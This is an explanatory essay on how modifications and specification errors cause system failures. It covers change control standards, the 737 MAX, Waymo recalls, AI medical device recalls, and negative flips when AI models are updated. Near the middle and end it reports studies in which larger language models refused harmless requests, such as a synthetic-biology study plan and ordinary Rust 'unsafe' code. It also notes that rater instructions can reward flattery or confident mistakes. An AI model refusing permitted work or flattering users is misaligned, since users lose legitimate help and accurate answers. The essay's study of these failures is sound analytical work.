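No amount of testing can bring the figure below 0.1%, because a pessimist can always suppose that the old version was only just good enough and the new one is no better. To claim a lower figure, the assessor needs evidence that the old version may have been much better than 1 in 1,000, or even free of faults.

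Weak confidence in the change can make the old record useless. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, with 90% confidence, the new version had to pass 100,000 tests to support a failure probability of about 1 in 8,800. The ordinary formula, which ignores the old version, asks for about 40,400 tests at 99% confidence. When the assessor was certain that the new version was no worse, 100,000 tests supported about 1 in 38,000, for which the ordinary formula needs 175,000. (The two methods make different kinds of claim, so the comparison is rough.)

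Littlewood and colleagues show that a seemingly cautious shortcut can be too optimistic, even if the new version of a system is certainly no worse than the old one. The shortcut is to start with the old version's range of likely failure probabilities and update it with the new version's test results.

Suppose, for example, that the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 demands. If the new version has the same two possibilities, passing 1,000 tests practically rules out the bad one, and the expected failure probability falls to about 1 in 2.3 million. But if the change improved the bad case to one failure in 1,000 demands, the remaining fault is harder to detect. A version with that fault has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the expected failure probability after passing them is about 1 in 3,700.

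### The assumption that carries the argument

All of this depends on c, the confidence that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues say this confidence could come from removing known defects, building the new version with better methods, or adding an independent safety monitor. Each leaves some doubt, and they suggest estimating that doubt from how often similar changes have reduced reliability. The published rates of faulty corrections are a starting point, though a faulty correction does not always make a system worse overall.

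Improving a part can also make the system worse. Littlewood and colleagues describe a new component that is more reliable by its own specification, but that specification misstates what the system needs. The dryer's new drive could have been better than the old one in every respect its manufacturer tested.

People already use such arguments informally. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe overall as before, and under the FDA's 510(k) process, reviewers check whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. But Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified c. Their method may be most useful for working backwards from a claim to find how confident people would have to be for it to hold.

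The same mathematics applies when a system stays the same but its surroundings change, if we assume that the new surroundings are no more demanding than the old ones. That assumption was false for the Ariane 4 software used on Ariane 5.

### Change control under IEC 61508

Change control is meant to give people grounds for believing a modification is safe. Under IEC 61508, it begins with a formal request that describes the proposed change, the reason for it and the hazards it could affect. For the dryer, someone would have had to write "replace the motor drive with a different model" and consider whether the drum could then hurt anyone.

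IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, requires no request for a "replacement in kind", such as an exact duplicate. The technician might have thought the successor drive qualified, since it did the same job and came from the same manufacturer.

The next step is the impact analysis, which should show that the dryer's 20-second timer relied on the old drive's braking. A team could easily miss this if the specification gave the time without the reason for it.

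Management then decides whether the work may go ahead, based on that analysis. (The FDA lets makers of AI devices get some planned changes approved in advance.)

If the change affects safety, the team must return to the appropriate phase of the life cycle and repeat every later phase as far as necessary. Fixing a mistyped timer value might mean going back only to programming. The new drive invalidates the reasoning behind the 20 seconds, so the team would have to return to the specification, perhaps replacing the fixed time with a requirement that the door stay locked until the drum is still. They would then have to redesign the interlock and test it again.

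How much the team must retest depends on the safety integrity level. For software, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends retesting the changed module at every level, and the other affected modules at level 2 and above. It also calls for either revalidating the whole system or running regression tests. Testing the dryer with a stop from full speed would have revealed its fault in 35 seconds.

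Finally, the team records the request, the analysis, the test results and every document it revised, so that the next technician can see why the door stays locked for as long as it does.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at level 4, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

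### The United Nations regulation on vehicle updates

Cars receive software updates far more often than most plant interlocks do, and a manufacturer may send the same update to vehicles in dozens of countries. The United Nations regulates these updates separately under R156, which came into force on 22 January 2021. It requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its system of managing updates and approval for each type of vehicle.

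*UN Regulation No 156*, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), requires the manufacturer to record the purpose of every update, the functions it may affect, and whether it affects compliance with any other vehicle regulation. The manufacturer must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation, and must have a procedure for checking whether existing test results "no longer cover the vehicle after modification". The new drive raised the same question about the dryer's record.

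R156 does not apply in the United States, where Jeep's 2025 update for the communications system cut power to some hybrids. It would have been right to ask which functions the update might affect, but the engineers could still have answered wrongly.

Approval authorities mostly check the manufacturer's procedures. The British authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the assessment in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as audit-based and very different from conventional vehicle regulation. A brake test can show that a car stops within a certain distance, whereas an audit shows that the company has a process for checking updates and follows it in the cases the auditor examines.

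Governments are still working out the details. *UN R156*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted a revision, known as the 01 series, in November 2025, with 42 votes in favour and none against. In March 2026, according to documents collected by the site, Germany reported trouble with a case in which one authority had certified a manufacturer's update system and another had approved the vehicle. In May, officials were still discussing how to number approvals so that they keep up with software updates.

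### Whether the procedures reduce failures

No published study seems to have compared failure rates in similar safety systems with and without IEC 61508's modification procedure, and R156 is too new to have a long record. That comparison would need a count of modifications, which HSE and the FDA did not have. It would also have to account for other differences between companies, since those with careful change control are probably careful in other ways.

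Accident reports often describe a skipped check that would have prevented the accident. That is a reason to do the check, but the reports leave out changes that skipped it and did no harm. The reports also include changes that went through formal procedures and still caused problems, as the A320's L104 software apparently did.

The nearest statistical evidence comes from surveys of teams working on ordinary business software. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly, with no lower failure rate. The surveys relied on teams' own accounts, and teams with riskier software may be more likely to need approval. Approval by an outside board is also very different from an engineer tracing what depends on a motor drive. The finding is a reason to put more effort into impact analysis and retesting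 than into outside approval.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 as an amended version of it. This normal practice lets a manufacturer rely on earlier approvals for parts that have not changed. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which altered how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

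Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only if both the wing's angle to the airflow and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended it to low speeds.

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | High | High and low |
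| Conditions for acting | High wing angle and high g-force | High wing angle |
| Largest single movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees at low speed |

The largest movement was now about four times as big. Removing the g-force condition also allowed one faulty angle sensor to set off MCAS in ordinary flight, because the software used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could act again five seconds after they stopped.

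Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that this rating did not require the more rigorous failure analysis that Boeing used for the two higher classes. The rating needed to be reassessed once the change allowed a larger movement and required fewer conditions for activation.

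The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, found in 2019 that the safety analyses had not been consistently updated as MCAS changed, that design assumptions had not been adequately reviewed, and that the extra workload for pilots had not been identified. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the revision to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but key certification engineers said they did not.

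The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots reacted when the stabiliser moved by itself, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause it. In both accidents that followed these tests, a faulty reading set off several other warnings at the same time, and the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The official findings count against Prokop's view that reasonable effort could not have revealed the problem, because Boeing knew it had changed MCAS, and it could have repeated the assessments using existing aviation procedures.

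The accidents are also hard to classify by cause. Boeing revised MCAS before any MAX entered service, so the revision would count as a specification or design error under HSE's scheme. It would be a later change if changes were counted from the first 737, as the FDA counted them from a product's first distribution.

### The cost of leaving a system alone

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing began work on a correction to MCAS, and the aircraft kept flying. In a December 2018 analysis, later published by a US House committee, the FAA estimated that without a correction the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The second crash happened before Boeing had finished the correction.

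While a correction is being tested, the known fault keeps causing failures. Suppose 1,000 infusion pumps run continuously with a fault that makes each one fail once in 10,000 hours. That is 2.4 failures a day, or 216 during a 90-day test. Releasing the correction immediately might carry a 10% chance of adding a fault ten times as frequent, which would cause 24 failures a day. If staff recognised the new fault and rolled back within a day, the old fault would return and cause about 214 more failures over the remaining 89 days, for a total of about 238. With a 10% chance of that outcome, the expected number of failures from immediate release is about 24, compared with 216 from waiting.

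Releasing changes quickly makes sense only if the failures are easy to notice and do limited harm. If a new fault could cause a fatal dose, nobody should use patients to find it. A staged rollout puts fewer people at risk, but it still uses patients to find the fault.

Delaying a fix is more dangerous when it closes a security hole, because attackers can use the published fix to find the hole. Microsoft released a fix for a hole in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that hole to lock computers around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 34% of NHS trusts in England, and that most of the infected NHS machines were running a supported version of Windows without the fix. Some scanners and other medical equipment ran an older version, and hospitals generally could not update this equipment without the supplier.

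Owners can sometimes reduce the danger without changing the software, by disconnecting a scanner from the network, restarting a Patriot every few hours or grounding an aircraft. Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. These measures also have drawbacks, and they are themselves modifications because they change how people use the system. A disconnected scanner can't send its images to a doctor in another building, so someone has to work out who depends on those images.

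## Specification errors in AI systems

Investigators could compare Mars Polar Lander's code with the written requirements and find the missing requirement, but nobody has written requirements for much of what an AI system does. That behaviour comes from a learned model, a program whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted until its outputs fit a set of examples. Developers mostly convey what they want through an informal specification, which describes the wanted behaviour using ordinary language, examples or ratings. No procedure can check such a specification completely.

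### What takes the place of a specification

Suppose the spin dryer's owner replaces the 20-second timer with a camera and a learned model, and the lock releases when the model classifies the drum as still. Staff photograph the drum 10,000 times and label each picture "moving" or "still". Engineers train the model on 8,000 pictures and test it on the other 2,000.

If two people separately label the pictures used as training data and compare results, they will catch most wrong labels. They can't confirm that the pictures cover every situation the camera will be used in, because nobody has a list of those situations.

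The training objective is the formula that determines which outputs count as better. Let p be the model's estimate of the probability that the drum is moving. If the formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the lock should release whenever p is below 50%. But if releasing the lock on a moving drum is 1,000 times as bad as keeping a still one locked, the lock should release only when:

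1,000 × p < 1 − p, or p < 1/1,001

That is about 0.1%. A computer can calculate exactly how well the model scores on either formula, but not whether 1,000 is the right number.

After a language model, such as one behind a chatbot, has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it using ratings from people who compare its answers under written instructions. These ratings are a substitute for a direct measure of how good the answers are. Developers can measure how often two raters agree, but if the instructions favor a confident tone, the raters may agree often and still reward confident mistakes.

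A company that builds a product on the model then adds a system prompt, text placed ahead of every conversation, such as "Answer questions about our pumps and do not give medical advice". People can read it and compare versions, as with an ordinary specification, but they can't be sure the model will follow it. If the model follows it in all of 1,000 test conversations, the formula for failure-free operation supports claiming a failure rate below about 1 in 330, and only for conversations like those tested.

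Some developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Developers can use these documents in training, for instance by having one model grade another's answers against them.

| Substitute | What people can check | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The model's score on it | Whether a better score means better behaviour |
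| Training data | Wrong labels, duplicates, known gaps | Whether every relevant situation is included |
| Raters' instructions | Agreement between raters | Whether the instructions reward the right things |
| System prompt | Its wording, and compliance in chosen tests | Compliance in every conversation |
| Published statement | Contradictions, and compliance in chosen cases | Compliance where the wording needs interpretation |

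These substitutes can also conflict. A developer might ask for frank answers in a published statement while the raters prefer flattering ones. An investigator looking for a specification error would first have to decide whether to treat the statement or the raters' preferences as the specification.

### Underspecification

Suppose the dryer's control panel has a light that is on whenever the motor drive is powering or braking the drum. With the old drive, every "moving" picture showed a blurred drum and the light on, and no "still" picture showed either. The model could have learned any of four rules, each of which would score 100% on the held-out pictures.

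| Rule for classifying the drum as moving | Drum coasting (blurred, light off) | Drum still, light on |
|---|---|---|
| The drum is blurred | Moving | Still |
| The light is on | Still, so the lock releases | Moving |
| Either is true | Moving | Moving |
| Both are true | Still, so the lock releases | Still |

When the technician fits the new drive, which lets the drum coast, two of the four rules will release the lock while the drum is still moving. The test score doesn't show which rule the model has learned. Training might well favour a rule that uses the light, because a bright dot in a fixed place is easier to detect than blur.

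The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 combinations, and if the pictures include 100 of these combinations, 2⁹²⁴ different rules fit the data perfectly.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly with only minor differences, such as the random numbers used to start training. The models did about equally well on held-out data but could behave differently in tests closer to real use. The experiments covered image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records, so the problem is not limited to one kind of model.

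Adding pictures of a coasting drum would exclude the two dangerous rules if engineers also reported the results for those pictures separately. If 20 of the 2,000 held-out pictures showed a coasting drum, a model that got all 20 wrong could still score 99% overall. But somebody has to think of coasting first, and the same was true of writing a better requirement for the timer.

The sentence "keep the door locked while the drum is moving" was correct and complete, even though the name suggests a specification error. A programmer who read it would not have used the light by accident. The failure counts as a specification error if the pictures are part of the specification, and as a design error if they are part of the work done to meet it. This distinction is rarely in doubt with conventional software.

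### Stress tests of OpenAI's Model Spec

A published statement has the advantage that people can look for faults in it before anything goes wrong. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did this with OpenAI's Model Spec, which they described as the only detailed one available to the public. (Anthropic has since published a detailed constitution for Claude.)

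The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that would force an answer to favour one value over the other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. Slanted versions of each request made neutral answers harder. The process produced over 410,000 scenarios.

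Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using the larger of the figures for the two values. They counted 1.5 or more as high. The standard deviation would be 1.5 if half the models scored 1 and half scored 4. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

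The test of five OpenAI models, all trained to comply with the same Model Spec, was more informative about specification errors than comparisons between companies, which may disagree because they want different things. Three judge models checked each answer against the Model Spec, and a majority vote decided whether it complied. An "ambiguous" verdict counted as a failure.

| 1,000 scenarios from each group | All five comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
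|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If one model fails where four others comply, the fault is probably in that model, since the others show that compliance was possible. But if five models give quite different answers and all fail, perhaps no answer could comply. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the last column as a sign of a problem in the specification.

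A rough calculation supports the idea of a shared cause. If the five models failed independently and equally often, the 82.1% in the bottom row would mean that each failed about 29% of the time. All five would then fail together in about 0.2% of scenarios (0.29⁵). The actual figure is more than 20 times as high. A faulty specification could explain this, but so could similar training or judges with the same blind spot.

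The examples are more convincing than the percentages. One request was for information that could help legitimate research but could also do harm, and the Model Spec did not list that risk among its restrictions. Supplying the information violated a safety principle, while withholding it violated the instruction to "assume best intentions". Unlike any of the tank controller's four errors, this is a contradiction, though it arises partly from a missing requirement.

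Another request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and the other the market. The judges faulted both for not taking "an objective point of view", though it is unclear what an objective answer would have been.

Zhang and colleagues also found gaps in the specification in cases where every answer complied with it. In one, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer forms of protection. Zhang and colleagues see this as a lack of detail in the specification. This is debatable, since a specification can reasonably set a minimum and leave the rest open.

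#### How far the judges agreed

The three judges flagged 48.1%, 35.5% and 36.5% of the same 5,000 answers, and any two of them agreed about 72% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each judge flagged 40% of answers at random, two would agree in 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%, of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

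Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In one disagreement, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. People could easily disagree about this case too.

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' verdicts. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

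The study is good evidence that the Model Spec contained contradictions and ambiguous wording. It can't show how often ordinary users run into them, because the researchers wrote every request to force a conflict. The researchers also sampled only a small share of the possible conflicts, less than 3% of the about 5.5 million pairs in a list of 3,307 values, and each pair can come up in many situations.

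### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Two recent studies count recalls of medical devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled products. Chen and colleagues found 162 such recalls.

| Cause in FDA records | Recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 68 | 42% |
| Still under investigation by the manufacturer | 37 | 23% |
| Device design | 13 | 8% |
| Changes to software, processes, suppliers or labels | 11 | 7% |
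| All others | 33 | 20% |

Software design and device design together account for 81 recalls, or 50%. (The paper's table gives 91, apparently by mistake.) The FDA's list has no category for faulty requirements, so the 50% is not the share caused by specification errors.

The share for AI-enabled devices is also not clearly higher than the 47% that Chen and colleagues report for software-related devices in general. If the 162 recalls were a random sample, Wilson's method would give an interval of 42% to 58%, which includes 47%. Changes account for 7 of the 75 software recalls of AI-enabled devices (9%), similar to the 8% for software recalls generally.

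In an August 2025 research letter, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues examined 950 devices. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, and 79 of those recalls (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance for sale. Lee and colleagues say this is about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process.

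This study also followed each device until its first recall. This matters because the share of recalls by age can mislead, as it did in the claims about older devices. After one year, 96.6% of devices had not had a recall. The figure was 93.5% after three years and 91.8% after five. So about 3.4% had a first recall in their first year. Among the rest, the risk was about 1.6% a year for the next two years and about 0.9% a year for the two years after that. This is reasonable evidence that AI-enabled devices are most likely to have a first recall soon after clearance.

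Early recalls suggest faults present from the start, but a manufacturer can also release a bad update within months. Lee and colleagues counted updates only if manufacturers had labelled them as recalls, and devices cleared after 2022 had little time to accumulate later recalls. They also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Testing a device on patients' data should expose some situations missing from its training data, but the difference may arise only because careful manufacturers are more likely to do such tests.

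#### The learned model and the software around it

Neither study separates faults in the learned model from faults in the rest of the device. A product on the FDA's list could be a large scanner with one feature that uses a learned model, and recalling that scanner for a loose part would count as a recall of an AI-enabled device.

Based on Chen and colleagues' categories, anywhere from zero to about 127 of the 162 recalls could concern the learned model. Those 127 were categorized under software, device design, "other" or an unfinished investigation. The remaining 35 had causes such as manufacturing processes, materials, labels or use errors, which are unlikely to involve the model.

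Lee and colleagues classified 109 of the 182 recalls they studied as diagnostic or measurement errors. This category could include both a model misreading a scan and a pump converting pounds to kilograms incorrectly. Someone would need to read the manufacturers' own investigations to tell how many recalls involved each kind of error.

When Zhang and colleagues compared two Claude models, the larger one often refused harmless biology requests, including one for a plan to study synthetic biology. They attribute the refusals mainly to a separate filter that Anthropic had added to that model, so retraining the model itself might not have helped.

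### Waymo's school-bus recall

Recall filings for driverless cars are more informative, because the manufacturer describes the defect and lists the software versions that contain it. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. They had sometimes stopped for a school bus, then driven on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

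All 50 states require vehicles to stop for a school bus showing these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Both requirements are reasonable, but they conflict when a car that has stopped for a school bus appears to be in its way.

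According to Waymo's report to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the stopped car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The first known case was on 22 September.

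Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November they installed a fix so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

Waymo left the form's cause field blank, so any classification is an interpretation. The cars had stopped, so they had evidently recognised the bus. The August release introduced the failure, since the feature for priority vehicles had existed earlier without causing it. But the correction suggests that the software already lacked a firm rule about which requirement should take precedence. CrowdStrike's missing value similarly did no harm until a later file used it. HSE could have filed the school-bus failures under either changes or specification.

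#### What happened after the correction

On 12 January 2026, two months after the correction, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a different sequence of events leading to the same outcome. The car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

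The worker made a mistake, but the design let that one wrong answer override the car's correct stop. A safety integrity requirement could have limited how often that might happen, for example by keeping the car stopped whenever its cameras showed an extended stop arm.

In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

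The timing could mean that the correction failed, that other faults produced the same behaviour, or that school districts were watching more closely. The period after the correction was also much longer. A fair comparison needs the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it said the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, which works out to roughly one for every 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus.

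### Floods, construction zones and police officers

Waymo's other recalls have different origins. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the software detected water that might be too deep, and that the car slowed down but did not stop. The filing doesn't establish whether nobody had required a stop on faster roads or the software failed to carry out an existing requirement. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its 3,791 cars could drive, but this did not change how they responded to water.

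The third recall covered 3,871 vehicles and followed 13 incidents in freeway construction zones. In six, in Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps. In the other seven, near San Francisco, they drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Failing to recognise a zone is a failure to learn a known requirement, because nobody doubted that the cars should stay out. Setting the wrong priority is closer to the school-bus conflict. Waymo's remedy addressed both problems and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

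In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo stopped using freeways across the country and announced two more recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes.

The other followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Much like the tank controller with the loose cable, the car's software seems to have lacked a requirement to respond safely when it lost a signal it depended on.

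| Recall | Most likely origin |
|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | A conflict between requirements, which a release activated |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | A missing requirement or a failure to carry out a known one |
| Construction zones, July 2026 | A failure to learn a known requirement, and a wrong priority |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Unclear |
| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | Probably a missing requirement |

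Five recalls from one company are too few to support percentages. But the filings include the range of software affected, which the medical device records lack. The school-bus recall covers software from the August 2025 release until the November correction, so the release evidently introduced the failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for an earlier Waymo recall, covers all software versions before one released in November 2024. The flood and construction-zone recalls both cover software going back to March 2022, which suggests that no recent update caused those failures. If the FDA published the same information, outsiders could test its 79% figure.

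### Whether specification errors are more common in AI

Specification errors seem likely to cause a larger share of failures in AI systems than in other systems, because so much of what people want from AI is unwritten. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions in a document OpenAI had written with some care, and several of Waymo's recalls involve a missing rule or a conflict between rules.

No study has measured the share, however. The closest comparison, 50% for AI-enabled devices against 47% for software-related devices, concerns design. Some of the clearest AI failures also involve requirements that everyone knew. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, larger models refused to write a short program using a feature of the Rust programming language called "unsafe", which is a normal part of the language and no threat to security. Smaller models handled the request correctly. OpenAI and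 Anthropic presumably already knew that they wanted their models to help with ordinary programming.

The answer also depends on whether the training data count as part of the specification. Suppose a driverless car fails 100 times. In 20 cases nobody had decided what it should do, in 60 the developers knew but the model had not learned it, and in 20 the conventional software was at fault. Specification errors account for 20% of the failures if the specification is only what people decided, but gaps in the training data could raise that to 80% if the data are included. Anyone who claims that AI has more specification errors is probably using the wider definition. A fair comparison would apply it to conventional systems too, where it would include a programmer's misunderstanding of what was required.

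### Whether the category still has a meaning

A more radical objection is that "specification error" means nothing when no complete specification exists. After any failure, someone can say that the data should have included that case. This is the hindsight objection again, and it is stronger here because there is no full list of requirements to check the case against.

Conventional specifications were never complete either, so the objection goes too far. The useful question is still what people knew beforehand, and it can often be answered for AI systems. For example, the rule about school buses was already law in every state, and the contradiction between assuming good intentions and avoiding harm was in the published Model Spec.

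One workable test for a specification error is whether fixing the failure required the developers to make a new decision about what they wanted. The school bus failure was partly a specification error, because Waymo had to decide that staying stopped for a school bus outranks getting out of its way. Failing to notice ramp-closure signs was not one by this test, because Waymo already wanted its cars to notice them. In the flood case, the answer depends on whether anyone at Waymo had already decided that a car should stop for deep water on a fast road.

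The test works best for narrow tasks, where people mostly agree on the right outcome once they have seen the case. It works poorly for the question about regional pricing, where the judges rejected both answers and reasonable people would disagree about what the right answer is. OpenAI could write a more detailed rule for such questions, but it would then be choosing a side, and some users would consider the new rule an error.

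## How updates change the behaviour of AI systems

Giving a language model a new rule is a modification, and it can change the model's answers to questions unrelated to the rule. Users may never learn about the change.

### What can change

Suppose a pump manufacturer puts an assistant on its website, using a language model that it rents from an AI company. Any of the parts in this table can change while the assistant keeps the same name and appearance.

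| Part | What it does | A change and a possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers inside the model | Training for shorter answers removes safety warnings |
| System prompt | Gives instructions ahead of every conversation | "Be friendly" makes the assistant agree with a customer's wrong diagnosis |
| Filters | Block some requests or answers | A stricter filter for violence blocks "How do I kill the motor?" |
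| Serving software | Runs the model and picks each word of the answer | A faster routine occasionally picks a nonsensical word |
| Tools | Programs the model can use, such as a parts search | The parts search switches from bar to psi, and the assistant still says "bar" |
| Retrieved data | Documents the model looks up | A new manual replaces one that still applied to older pumps |

The AI company controls the weights and the software that runs them, so the assistant can start behaving differently even if the pump manufacturer changes nothing. The company can also retire the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after complaints.

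Some services switch models from one request to the next. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports that Google's Gemini can choose a model based on the request's difficulty, and that paying users who reach certain limits may continue with a lighter one. In a technology magazine's poll, over 60% of more than 1,200 voters thought Gemini had got worse in recent months. The voters were self-selected readers, so the poll doesn't measure quality, and nobody has shown that model switching was responsible.

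Businesses can often ask for a dated version of a model, whose weights stay the same. This protects them from changes caused by retraining until the provider retires that version, but not from faults in the serving software.

### Why a small change can have distant effects

A programmer could have searched the tank controller's code for the name of the level reading, but this kind of search doesn't work on a learned model, because each weight can contribute to a huge number of answers.

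A toy version of the pump assistant adds up one number for each idea in a question and answers "yes" if the total is positive. The numbers are 0.2 for "rinse the pump", −0.6 for "water" and −0.45 for "petrol". It therefore wrongly answers "no" when asked about rinsing the pump with water, and training corrects this by raising the numbers for "rinse the pump" and "water" by 0.3 each.

| Question | Right answer | Total before training | Total after training |
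|---|---|---|---|
| Can I rinse the pump with water? | Yes | −0.4, so "no" | 0.2, so "yes" |
| Can I rinse the pump with petrol? | No | −0.25, so "no" | 0.05, so "yes" |

Nobody trained the model on petrol, but its answers to both questions depend on the same number. A real model has billions of these numbers, called weights, and engineers usually can't work out which answers will change when the weights do. They have to test the new version and hope that the tests include the questions whose answers have changed.

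A change to the system prompt that is meant for one situation can also affect all the others, because the model processes the whole prompt before every answer. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still just predicting the next word.

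### Negative flips

The question about petrol is a negative flip, a case that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a developer gives both versions the same 1,000 questions, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. Negative flips can still occur within that improvement, for example if 60 answers change from wrong to right and 40 change from right to wrong.

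| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version is better overall, but half of its 80 mistakes are new. These can do more harm than the old ones if people have learned where the old version was unreliable. For example, the pump manufacturer might have staff check every answer about electrical wiring, but the new mistakes might be about cleaning, which they don't check.

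The two accuracy figures don't show how many flips there were. On a test of 1,000 cases, a rise from 90% to 92% could come from 20 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 100 positive flips and 80 negative ones.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If each was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would change about 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong. So retraining a model can introduce new errors even if the developer didn't intend to change anything.

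Negative flips are harder to count in a chatbot because it picks its words partly at random. If a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, about 9% of its answers will change from right to wrong between two runs of the same test (0.9 × 0.1), even without an update. A developer needs this baseline before attributing negative flips to a new version.

### Reducing negative flips

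A developer could avoid every negative flip by keeping the old model, but would lose the new model's improvements. Training the new model to imitate the old one, called distillation, has a similar drawback because the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which gives more weight to imitation on the training examples that the old model got right.

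They tested several methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using the same kind of model for both versions.

| Method | Error rate of the new model | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% |
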